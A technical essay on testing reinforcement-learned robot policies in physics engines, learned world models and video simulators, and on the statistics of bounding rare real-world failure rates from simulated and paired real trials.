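A constant simulator error changes the rate of rare failures by a larger factor than the rate of common ones. Suppose the robot's smallest safety margin in each episode follows a normal distribution, and the robot falls when the margin drops below zero. If the average margin in simulation is 4 standard deviations, the simulated robot falls in about 3 of 100,000 episodes. If the simulator overstates every margin by half a standard deviation, the real robot falls in about 23 of 100,000, more than seven times as many. For a robot with an average simulated margin of 1 standard deviation, the same error raises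 the fall rate from 16% to 31%, less than double.

In drone tests by Coursey and colleagues, the gap between simulated and real results depended on where the failure limit was set. A learned controller adjusted the drone's target velocity by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction to counter the wind, and conventional controllers handled the rest of the flight control. The team made five real flights, four on a short route and one on a long route, then repeated them in simulation with the estimated wind and added turbulence. They measured how far the drone strayed from the straight line between waypoints.

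| Measure | Short route, real | Short route, simulated | Long route, real | Long route, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation | 1.18 m | 0.49 m | 1.29 m | 0.54 m |
| Largest deviation | 4.62 m | 2.00 m | 4.99 m | 2.04 m |
| Time more than 2 m off course | 15.9% | 0% | 20.7% | 0.2% |
| Time more than 5 m off course | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average deviation was about 2.4 times as large in reality as in simulation. With a 2-metre limit, the simulation predicted almost no violations, but the real drone was outside the limit 16% to 21% of the time. With a 5-metre limit, the drone passed in both settings. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the gap between simulation and reality may be acceptable where such a wide corridor is available. But on the long route, the simulation predicted a margin of about 3 metres, and the real drone came within about 1 centimetre of the limit.

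Much of this gap probably came from sources other than the physics engine. In simulation, the drone always faced the same way, whereas the real autopilot turned it towards each waypoint. The real drone's behaviour differed most from the simulation when it flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone. The real drone was also a different model of similar size and ran different low-level control software. A more accurate model of the air would not have corrected these differences. The comparison therefore measures the error of the whole test set-up, and five flights are too few to show how that error varies with the wind.

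### Fitting the simulator to the robot

A common remedy is to measure the robot's physical properties and enter them in the simulator. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for the humanoid's manufacturer, measured how much torque its motors produce at different speeds. They reduced each curve to a torque limit and a speed limit, which are 60 newton-metres and about two revolutions per second for the knee. They also calculated how strongly the inertia of each motor's rotor resists movement at the joint:

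J_joint = N² · J_rotor,

where N is the gear ratio. With a ratio of 10, the rotor's inertia counts a hundredfold, so leaving it out can cause a large error.

The simulated and real robots had similar patterns of hip and knee movement when walking at 0.6 metres per second and running at 2 metres per second. This supports the model for steady movement but provides little evidence about recovery from a stumble. Fixed motor limits also cannot represent a motor that weakens as it heats up.

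Engineers can instead adjust the simulator until its behaviour matches recordings from the robot. Dao and Fern's method compares how often each joint position, joint speed and motor command occurs in simulation and on hardware. For each quantity, it sorts the values from each source and averages the differences between the two lists. The method doesn't require aligning the two recordings in time, which is difficult because small differences soon make them diverge.

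The team first tried to recover six known values of joint friction and rotor inertia from a second simulator that stood in for the real robot. With clean data, the method was nearly exact. When they added strong noise and timing errors, its average error was 19%, versus 86% for a method that directly compared the joint recordings over time.

The adjustable settings must also be able to represent the cause of the mismatch. When Dao and Fern added a spring to one of the stand-in robot's joints, no combination of friction and inertia could reproduce its effect. Policies retrained with the best-fitting settings performed far worse than the original policy.

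Learned motor models are more flexible. Dao and Fern trained a small neural network to correct each motor's torque based on recent joint positions and speeds. When they tied a real spring to the Go2's leg, the original policy drifted by more than 2 metres under some commands and failed when told to walk in one sideways direction. After they fitted the torque correction and retrained the policy, the worst drift was about 0.4 metres. For the robot on its hind legs, the same approach cut the forward drift during one sideways command from 1.2 to 0.2 metres.

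The extra flexibility can also make the simulator worse. In the simpler test with known friction and inertia values, the learned corrections did not help. Those fitted to predict only one time step ahead widened the gap, because their errors built up over longer runs. In one turning test on the real robot, the error in angle fell from 12 degrees to 3, but the robot's unwanted movement across the floor grew from a few centimetres to almost 30.

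The recordings totalled a little over four minutes of movement. A robot that falls once in several hundred hours would almost certainly not fall in that time. Even in a much larger set of recordings, falls would have little effect on the comparison. If one episode in 1,000 ended in a fall, that episode would supply only about 0.1% of the data, so a simulator could match the recordings well without reproducing the fall.

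Dao and Fern tested a walking policy on Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics. Whenever they commanded the physical robot to walk backwards, it became unstable and fell over backwards. They therefore had no recordings of successful backward walking, and their program found no simulator settings that reproduced the fall. Policies retrained in the adapted simulator failed in the same way.

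Adding the falls to the data did not solve the problem. The program could match them with any settings that made the simulated robot fall, even ones that made no physical sense. Weak motors, a slippery floor or a misplaced centre of mass can all make a robot fall backwards, and a policy retrained to cope with the wrong cause may still fall. Falls also vary widely once the robot is out of control, partly because the policy has had so little training in that situation. Digit's failure was easy to find because it happened every time, but a rare fall would leave far less data for identifying the cause.

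### Testing in a second physics engine

Chen and colleagues trained their policy in one physics engine, then ran it in two others, MuJoCo and Webots, before using it on hardware. A gait that exploits an error in one engine may fail in another that lacks the error, so this check can catch some problems without a hardware test. Chen and colleagues do not report how many failures the check caught or how many appeared only on the real robot.

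Different physics engines can share errors, so passing a test in several of them is limited evidence that a behaviour will work on the real robot. They may all treat bodies as rigid and use the same inaccurate motor limits, for example, and none of them includes an oil film unless somebody adds it. If a behaviour passes in one engine and fails in another, the second engine may be the one that is wrong. Engineers need paired trials on the real robot to find out which engine is more accurate and to correct for its errors.

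Physics engines can give different results even on very simple tests. In *RFW-W*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped 2,257 simulated objects in four engines. The verdict was the same in all four for 80.77% of the objects. In a different check on 200 objects with moving parts, 99.5% passed in all four engines, but this test lasted only one second and held each object's base in place. These rates suggest that agreement depends heavily on the test, but neither test included a robot or a policy, so the rates do not apply to walking.

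Learned driving software can pass a test in one simulator and fail the same test in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping model that drove along the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators, failing in two and passing in the third. This single example does not show how often results differ between simulators.

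### When the same test gives different results

The same test can also pass on one run and fail on the next in the same simulator, even if the policy and all the starting conditions stay the same. Software engineers call such tests flaky. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), repeated runs of the driving simulator CARLA varied significantly even though they had the same starting conditions and sequence of events.

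Measured rates of flakiness in driving tests differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of simulated tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study by Amini and colleagues in which 4% to 68% of tests were flaky by one measure, depending on the configuration, and up to 74% by another.

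Valle and colleagues describe the likely causes of variation between runs for a wheeled robot in the simulator Gazebo. The computer may run parallel tasks in a different order, process a camera image more slowly or deliver a message late. Tiny rounding differences can then grow over an episode. Because some of this variation comes from the test computer, the failure rate may differ between a heavily loaded machine and an idle one. The delays on either machine may also differ from those on the robot's own computer.

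Flaky tests make it hard to check a repair by replaying an old failure. If a case fails in 30% of runs, one successful replay is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired policy would also pass 70% of the time. Engineers would need nine successful replays in a row before the chance of the unrepaired policy passing them all fell below 5%. Discarding flaky cases, as the 2022 driving study did when it assembled its dataset, would be a mistake in a safety test. A case that sometimes passes and sometimes fails is probably close to the boundary between passing and failing, where the simulator's errors matter most.

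A program by Valle and colleagues shortens a failing test by removing parts of it and rerunning what is left several times to check that the same kind of failure still occurs. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out events that added variation without contributing to the failure.

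## Testing in simulators learned from recorded data

Engineers can also replace the physics engine with a neural network. They record a robot in operation and train the network to predict how the robot will move next. This learned simulator, also called a world model, can reproduce effects that nobody has written into an engine, such as play in the gears or a foot sinking into a mat, but it has to learn them from the recordings.

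### Running on its own predictions

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, describe a learned simulator for ANYmal that advances in steps of 20 milliseconds:

1. The network reads the robot's last 32 states and the commands sent to its joints.
2. It predicts the next state, which consists of 45 numbers such as joint angles and body speed. A separate output predicts ground contacts and falls.
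3. The policy reads the predicted state and chooses the next command.
4. The prediction and the command join the history, and the cycle repeats.

After 32 steps, the history consists entirely of predictions, so an early error can affect everything that follows. Policy training runs this simulator for 100 steps, or 2 seconds, at a time.

To limit the build-up of errors, Li and colleagues train the network on sequences of eight of its own predictions. A common alternative, teacher forcing, supplies the recorded state before every prediction. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh, compares the two methods on recordings left out of training. Teacher forcing was slightly more accurate one step ahead but less accurate over 2 seconds. Over that time, its joint-angle error was 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 degrees for the other method. Its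 position error was 0.84 metres over 1.5 metres travelled, compared with 0.51 metres. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller position error than either method, at 0.45 metres.

At the average rates Singh measured in the audit, a small error grows about 3.4-fold in 2 seconds in a simulator trained on single steps, and shrinks by more than half in one trained on eight steps. A developer who checks predictions only one step ahead can therefore choose the worse simulator.

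Learned simulators are attractive because they run fast and need no hand-built model of motors or contact. Li and colleagues trained their simulator in 50 minutes and a policy inside it in another five. They ran policies trained this way on a real ANYmal and a Unitree G1 humanoid. However, the simulator's initial training data came from a physics engine, so it could have learned that engine's errors. In a follow-up, *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a walking policy for ANYmal from real recordings alone and ran it on the robot. They collected about an hour of walking data.

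### Video models for robot arms

Testing robot arms that work from camera images requires a simulator that also predicts what the cameras will see. Building a realistic physics model of every object and background is slow, so several laboratories now use video generators instead. Many of the policies they test learned from demonstrations, but the testing problem is the same for reinforcement-learned policies.

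*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest real-world comparison among these studies. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 using recordings of robots. The model receives the current view from four cameras and the policy's planned arm movements, and generates the next images. The policy then plans its next movements from those images.

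The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second video ended in success. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests with altered scenes. The model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. When the team changed the background or added unfamiliar objects for one policy, predicted and real success rates had a linear correlation of 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions.

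Choromanski and colleagues also used the model to search for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand near the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This is a good use of a learned simulator, because testers can check each suspected failure on hardware. The team gave no estimate of how many dangerous behaviours the search missed. The model also simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

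Later work reports even higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies over 90 sessions each. The language model GPT-5 judged the generated videos. But the video model received the actions that each policy had taken in the session, so the policy never had to react to the generated images. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a similar replay test with seven policies. To test a new policy this way, a developer must first run it on the real robot to record its actions.

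Other video models make tasks look too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports this for both models it tested, based on five real attempts for each combination of three policies and three tasks. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the video model showed a clean lift. The benchmark's explanation is that the model had mostly seen successful lifts in training and generated the usual outcome. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares video models with a physics engine and fits a line to the older models' results:

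predicted success rate = 0.919 × actual success rate + 0.087.

On this line, a policy that always fails would still appear to succeed in about 9% of attempts. *DreamTrue* proposes a model that reduces the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of 7.1 points is still far too large for measuring rare failures, because the success rates of a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts and one that fails 50 times differ by less than 5 points.

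Veo's predicted success rates were too low and those of other models too high, so testers cannot apply one standard correction. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a new policy that reaches new states or exploits a modelling error. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says a simulator should preserve ranking, predicted success and "risk profile", but its key measure is the correlation between predicted and actual success rates. That correlation can be high even if the simulator omits the rarest and most dangerous failures.

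### Falls missing from the ANYmal simulator

In a November 2026 audit, Singh examined the ANYmal simulator, from its training data to the policies trained inside it. Singh started from the code, the trained network and the single data file that Li and colleagues had released. The rebuilt network matched the released code exactly in its outputs and training calculations, so programming mistakes in the rebuild are unlikely to explain the results.

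The data file has 10,000 rows covering 200 seconds of simulated walking on flat ground. The robot trots throughout and never falls. A thigh touches the ground in just one row.

Three policies that Singh trained in simulators built from this file fell in all 80 episodes in a separate physics model of ANYmal, where the original policy fell once. Inside the learned simulators, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall. From those 512 episodes, a tester would conclude with 95% confidence that the policy falls less than 1% of the time, but the 80 physics episodes put the rate above 96%.

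The simulators also missed falls that were about to happen. Singh gave them the true states leading up to real falls in the physics model, and they predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in no more than 12% of cases. Training had led the failed policies into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original policy. Policies can also exploit errors in a physics engine, but its equations of motion still apply in unfamiliar states. The learned simulators had no recorded falls to constrain their predictions in such states.

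A simulator trained on the same file can also predict too many falls. Singh built a version with five prediction outputs instead of one, and it predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17. The training data contained no falls, so it could not correct either kind of error.

### Measuring the simulator's uncertainty

A simulator that could report when its predictions were unreliable would be much safer to use. In their follow-up, Li and colleagues gave the network five outputs that each predict the next state. If they disagree, the simulator is probably in unfamiliar territory, so training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

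adjusted reward = r − λ · u,

where u is the disagreement and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator but collided or failed to walk when tested outside it. With λ at 2 or above, they often just stood still. A value of 1 worked well, but a developer needs tests outside the learned simulator to find this out.

Singh examined whether the disagreement also reliably measures the size of the error. If it were a calibrated standard deviation, about 68% of true outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. After 100 steps, only 4.6% did. The disagreement was still useful for ranking errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though part of this correlation arises because both error and disagreement grow over time. After adjusting for the run and the number of steps, the correlation was 0.42.

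The disagreement was also too small, by a factor that grew with the number of steps predicted. Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 steps and 42 after 368 steps to cover 68% of outcomes. A tester who corrected it using one-step predictions would still be badly overconfident about a two-second run.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, identifies three reasons for this:

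- Even one step ahead, the five outputs agree more closely than their accuracy justifies.
- They share most of one network, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
- The simulator averages their predictions after each step and gives all five the same average as input, which stops their differences from building up.

Letting each output continue from its own predictions raised coverage after 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. A separate correction factor for each number of steps brought one-standard-deviation coverage close to the expected 68%, but only 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. Errors larger than two standard deviations were therefore about three times as common as expected, and a failure that the simulator misses altogether is likely to be one of these large errors.

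Each output also estimates its own random variation σ, but the training formula drives this estimate towards zero. Training compares the true value y with a random sample from the prediction, which has mean μ. The expected squared error is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

so the network can always reduce it by making σ smaller, however variable the robot's motion really is. In the released simulator, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error one step ahead. Li and colleagues had taken the low value as a sign that the robot's motion contained little randomness.

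### More accurate simulators and worse policies

Singh next tested whether a more accurate simulator produces better policies. Singh gave 18 copies of the released simulator a small amount of extra training on data from the separate physics model. All 18 then predicted that model's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced failing policies, most of which either fell often or barely followed commands. At the original learning rate, 20 extra training steps were enough to cause this. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all produced failing policies, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

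Running a known policy inside each simulator worked much better. Singh used the original study's policy, which walks well in the physics model. He measured how closely it followed commands in each simulator and how much the five outputs disagreed. Each measure's ranking of the 19 simulators, including the original, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well their policies performed in the physics model.

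This test also exposed a problem in a simulator trained from scratch on six million steps of data. That simulator was more accurate than the original at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the known policy fell in 39% of episodes inside it, compared with 1 of 80 episodes in the physics model.

The method needs a policy that already works, which a team building its first robot may not have. It was also a secondary test in Singh's plan, and the main comparisons were inconclusive. All 19 simulators were derived from the same original, so testing with the known policy may have measured little more than how much each copy differed from that original.

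Singh carried out the audit alone, with AI assistance, and no independent group has reproduced it. It covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, using a hand-built physics model and no hardware. The rebuilt simulators had about 0.13% as much training data as was reported for the original. Policy training was also short, and even the policies trained in the released simulator fell in about a third of episodes. The results are good evidence that an accurate learned simulator can hide failures, but they do not show how often this happens in other systems.

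### What recordings of normal operation leave out

A network learns to predict falls from examples labelled as falls. If every recorded step is labelled "no fall", the network gets the best training score by predicting no fall for all of them. Its predictions in other situations depend on how it generalises from those steps. More recordings of normal walking improve its predictions of normal walking, but they do not show what happens after the robot loses its balance.

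Running the simulator for longer doesn't add the missing evidence, because it produces no new observations of the real robot. By the 3/p rule, 200 seconds without a fall rules out only rates above about 54 falls per hour. An hour of recordings without a fall would lower that limit to three falls per hour, but Li and colleagues' real data contained no falls or collisions either.

Some models can generate failures that are missing from their robot recordings. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a video model for robot arms that generated missed grasps and arms stopping short of the target, even though its final training stage used only successful demonstrations. Its earlier training may have helped, and a missed grasp looks much like a successful one until the last moment. A robot tumbling down a staircase has much less in common with normal walking, so that kind of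 failure may be harder to generate. Generating plausible failures is also easier than generating them as often as they occur in reality.

### The cost of adding failures

The obvious remedy is to include failures in the training data. A robot arm that fails may do little more than drop some objects, but each fall can damage a walking robot, and someone has to stand it back up. Li and colleagues trained their first simulator to predict falls and then kept updating it while the policy learned. This caused more than 20 failures per training run on average, which they considered too many for a real robot, so they did this part in a physics engine.

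Collecting falls from normal use is slow. At one fall in 500 hours, even a fleet as busy as Boston Dynamics' would record only about 200 falls a year. Those falls will have many different causes, and retraining the policy may change how the robot falls.

A physics engine can easily generate data on falls, but its errors are greatest near failure, and a simulator learned from that data may reproduce them. Singh's six million steps of physics-engine data included heavy disturbances, random movements and policies that often fell. Policies trained in the resulting simulators still did not walk. In one simulator, the policy learned to end each episode immediately because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. However, this is a poor test of whether including falls in the training data helps, because Singh later found mistakes in how the simulators scaled the data and had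 trained them on only a fraction of it.

Adding failures to the training data can also make a simulator more pessimistic without making it more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tests ways to correct over-optimistic models of robot arms. Training on new failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it lowered the model's ratings of successful actions as well as failing ones. The proposed method, CureWM, was better at separating successful actions from failing ones. It requires altered actions that a robot can carry out and outcomes that someone can verify, and its hardware tests covered only two objects on one robot. The paper does not test whether the corrected model ranks policies correctly.

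The proportion of failures in the training data also affects how often the simulator predicts them. Suppose a robot cannot detect a wet floor until it slips. If half of the training recordings come from wet floors, the network will predict slips far more often than they occur at a site where floors are wet 1% of the time. To estimate the failure rate at that site, engineers would have to correct for the difference, as the weights do in importance sampling.

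## What simulated trials can prove about the real robot

Results from a physics engine or a learned simulator become evidence about the real robot only when testers compare them with results from real trials. The most direct comparison is a paired trial, in which testers run the same condition once on the real robot and once in the simulator. Each paired trial has four possible outcomes.

| | Real robot passes | Real robot fails |
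|---|---|---|
| **Simulated robot passes** | Shared pass | Missed failure |
| **Simulated robot fails** | False alarm | Predicted failure |

The real failure probability is the chance of landing in the right-hand column. Predicted failures cannot be more common than simulated failures as a whole, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + m,

where p_sim is the failure probability in the simulator and m is the probability of a missed failure. This holds for any simulator, however poor. If the simulated robot fell in every episode, m would be zero, but p_sim would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

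Developers can measure p_sim as precisely as they like by running more simulations, but measuring m requires real runs. If 300 paired trials produce no missed failure, the 3/p rule puts m below about 1% with 95% confidence. Even if a billion simulated episodes then ran without failure, p_sim would be close to zero but the upper bound on the total would still be about 1%. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 paired trials without a missed failure, as many real trials as they would need without a simulator. At 100 trials a day, this would take 300 days.

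Simulation can tighten the bound when failures are common enough to appear in the real trials. If the real robot fails in 6 of 300 trials, those trials alone bound its failure probability at about 3.9%. If the simulator predicted all six failures, and many further simulations put p_sim at 2%, the inequality lowers the bound to 3%. But if the real robot passes all 300 trials, those trials alone give a bound of 1%, which the simulator cannot improve.

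Some missed failures happen by chance. If the real and simulated robots each fall in 30% of runs from the same condition, independently of each other, then the real robot will fall while the simulated one stays up in 21% of paired trials from that condition, even if the simulator is perfect. These chance mismatches make the bound looser but don't invalidate it. The bound also holds only if testers draw the paired conditions from the nominal distribution, so paired trials on a clean laboratory floor don't limit the rate of missed failures in a workshop with oil on the floor.

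### Measures that rank policies

Most studies of simulator accuracy examine whether a simulator ranks several policies in the same order as real trials do, rather than estimating m. Many use measures from SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER and compared it with real trials. One of its measures is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 when the paired rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.

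The other is the mean maximum rank violation, which the SIMPLER team introduced. For two policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the violation is

|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator reverses their order, and 0 otherwise.

The measure takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all the policies. For example, three policies might succeed in 90%, 80% and 50% of real trials and in 60%, 70% and 30% of simulated ones. The simulated results reverse the order of the first two, whose real success rates differ by 0.1, so the result is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Because violations are weighted by the real difference, a swap between two nearly equal policies, which may be noise, counts less than a swap between a good policy and a bad one.

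A low violation and a high correlation show that a developer can use the simulator to choose between policies. Li, Hsu and colleagues intended SIMPLER only for comparing the relative performance of policies, not for reproducing real behaviour exactly or replacing real trials.

Neither correlation nor rank violation can show that a policy is safe. If three policies fail in 4%, 2% and 1% of real episodes and in 0.04%, 0.02% and 0.01% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0. Both scores are perfect, yet the simulator understates every failure rate a hundredfold. Rank violation also stays low when a simulator misorders two reliable policies. If one policy fails once in 1,000 real episodes and another once in 10,000, a simulator that reverses them gets a near-perfect score of 0.0009. A developer who trusts this ranking releases the policy that fails ten times as often.

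These measures were still standard in 2026, and the results are mixed even for ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions.

| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
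| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |

The correlations vary widely between types of test, which the averages don't show. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when testers changed the wording of the instructions. When they changed the lighting or the image quality, its rank correlation was zero, and it put the policy that did best on the real robot in fourth place. With only five policies, even a correlation of 0.7 in one type of test is weak evidence, because a random ranking reaches it about 12% of the time. Fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised its average correlation to 0.875. But a fine-tuned network is a different policy, so a developer who relied on this result would have to put the fine-tuned version on the real robot too.

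A simulator that predicts real performance well for one policy can predict it badly for another. In *AutoEval* (2025), a policy that performed very poorly in SIMPLER at putting a toy eggplant in a sink had a high success rate on the real robot. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that learn partly from human demonstrations, calculates correlations between simulated and real results over 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling tasks gives more data but can inflate the correlation. If some tasks are easy both in simulation and on the real robot, and others are hard in both, the results will correlate even if the simulator cannot rank the methods within any one task.

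A safety case would need the probability that the real robot's performance exceeds a stated threshold, given the simulated result. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from NVIDIA, lists this probability among its measures but leaves it to future experiments.

### Correcting a simulated average

Paired trials can also correct a simulator's estimate of one policy's average performance. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. In its simpler, two-stage form, the estimate is

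average of (Y − f) over n paired trials + average of f over N further simulations,

where Y is the real score in a condition and f is the simulated score in the same condition. The second average is precise because N is large, but it contains the simulator's bias. The first average measures that bias and removes it. The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the paired and the further conditions come from the same distribution.

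In one experiment, an arm that had learned to pick up a tomato had to pick up other objects, with partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 60 paired trials, its average score was 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in simulation. The average over 700 further simulations was 0.174. The corrected estimate is therefore

0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232.

The correction helps more when the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores themselves. Here the differences had a variance of 0.054, compared with 0.104 for the real scores, so simulation accounted for about half of the variation and real trials had to average out only the rest. With the main version of SureSim, which pools the paired and the additional simulations, the width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken about 80 real trials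 instead of 60, so SureSim saved 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, π0, it saved a little over 20%.

The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy food and kitchenware, while the further simulations used different objects from a public collection, which the team filtered for similar shapes and categories. If these extra objects are harder to grasp, the corrected estimate will be too low, and the paired trials cannot reveal the error. Robot makers would face the same problem if they simulated thousands of staircases from a design library but ran paired trials only on the few in their own building.

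### When the correction makes things worse

SureSim did not help in every experiment. When the team placed objects only in the three easiest starting positions, real trials alone gave a narrower interval than SureSim, and adding more simulations made no difference. In that experiment, π0's real scores averaged 0.983 and had almost no correlation with its simulated scores (about −0.05). The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice the 0.014 variance of the real scores.

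The condition for a benefit follows from the variance of a difference:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2·Cov(Y, f).

With plentiful simulation, the uncertainty in the second average disappears and only Var(Y − f)/n remains. Real trials alone leave Var(Y)/n. The correction therefore helps only if

Cov(Y, f) > ½·Var(f).

The covariance of the real and simulated scores has to exceed half the variance of the simulated scores. A positive correlation is not enough if the simulated scores vary much more than the real ones.

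When failures are rare and every episode is scored as a pass or a failure, adding simulated trials makes the estimate of the failure probability more precise only if the real robot fails in more than about half of the conditions where the simulated robot fails. A simulator that errs toward predicting failure can easily fall below that threshold. For example, one that predicts every real failure but adds nine false alarms for each makes the estimate less precise than real trials alone would.

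In the experiment with the easy positions, the robot nearly always succeeded, so the simulator could help only by predicting which few trials would go wrong, and it couldn't. Safety tests of a policy close to release present the same difficulty, because such a policy also rarely fails. SureSim's two policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations, so the savings of 20% to 25% may not carry over to reinforcement-learned controllers. The method also bounds only average performance, and an average score of 0.98 doesn't show whether the robot occasionally drops an object or swings its arm into a person.

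### A reinforcement-learned walking robot

A related method, control variates, multiplies the simulated scores by a factor β before subtracting them. With the best β and plentiful simulation, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − ρ²) · Var(Y) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. In theory this never does worse than real trials alone, because a useless simulator gets a β of zero. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, found large savings for a road vehicle, where simulated and real distances to the nearest other car had a correlation of 0.995. With simulation, 138 real samples gave the precision of 807.

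In one test, a four-legged robot with a reinforcement-learned policy was given 200 speed commands, each for two seconds, in simulation and on hardware. The error was how far the robot's speed strayed from the command. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and using the simulator did not reduce the number of real trials needed. A simulator can reproduce the general way a robot walks and still barely predict which commands the robot will follow badly.

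The team then used 50 of the paired trials to fit a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired trials could now replace 200, but fitting the model took another 50, for a total of 195. The best variant reduced the variance by 6%, about as much as 13 more real trials would have. Fitting the model might be worth the 50 trials if it also worked for later versions of the policy, which the team did not test.

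Luo and colleagues state that their method deals with averages and may not capture safety-critical concerns. The method also needs failures in the paired trials to calculate how well simulated failures correlate with real ones, and a policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes will probably not fail in 300 paired trials. Badithela and colleagues also warn about small samples. In their tests, which used one simulator in place of the real robot, control-variate intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulations grew.

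### Intervals that hold with any simulator

Researchers have since looked for ways to use simulators without trusting them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) adopts SureSim's two-stage estimate for fine manipulation. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, do without pairing altogether. Their method tests every possible value μ of the robot's true average by betting against it. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each real result y multiplies it by

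1 + λ·(y − μ),

where λ is the stake, which the bettor has to choose before seeing y. If μ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Any value against which the wealth does reach 20 is therefore ruled out at 95% confidence. Simulators enter only through the choice of stakes. The method starts with a whole bank of them and shifts its trust towards those that match the real results so far. Bad simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid, and testers can stop whenever they like.

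Chen and Weng report that their method gave intervals about 52% narrower than the methods they compared it with, and about 10% narrower with ten or fewer real trials. The tests included a Unitree G1 humanoid following speed commands and a four-legged Go2 struck by a swinging pendulum. For the pendulum test, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions that contained no robot model. Much of the gain evidently comes from a good guess at the average and spread of the results, and little of it has to come from physics.

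With rare failures, the gain disappears. Let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and suppose the real robot passes every trial. To avoid losing everything at the first failure, the bettor has to keep λ above −1/(1 − μ), so each pass multiplies the wealth by less than 1/(1 − μ). After n passes, the wealth can have reached 20 only if

(1 − μ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which is the 3/p rule again. Even perfect knowledge of the robot could not beat this limit.

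The same limit applies to every method that is meant to hold with any simulator. Such a method has to work even if the robot never fails in simulation but the real robot fails with probability p for a reason the simulator leaves out. The real robot then passes n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the method gave an upper bound on p below about 3/n after n real trials without a failure, it would be wrong too often in this case. A developer who wants a stronger conclusion has to assume something about the simulator.

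### Aiming the real trials

Developers don't have to pick real trials at random, because they can use simulation to find conditions in which the robot might fail. They can then run the real robot in those conditions, as Shi and colleagues did when they reproduced on hardware the attack that made the simulated ANYmal lose its balance. Each trial shows whether a predicted failure also happens on the real robot, and a few dozen can uncover faults that thousands of ordinary trials would miss.

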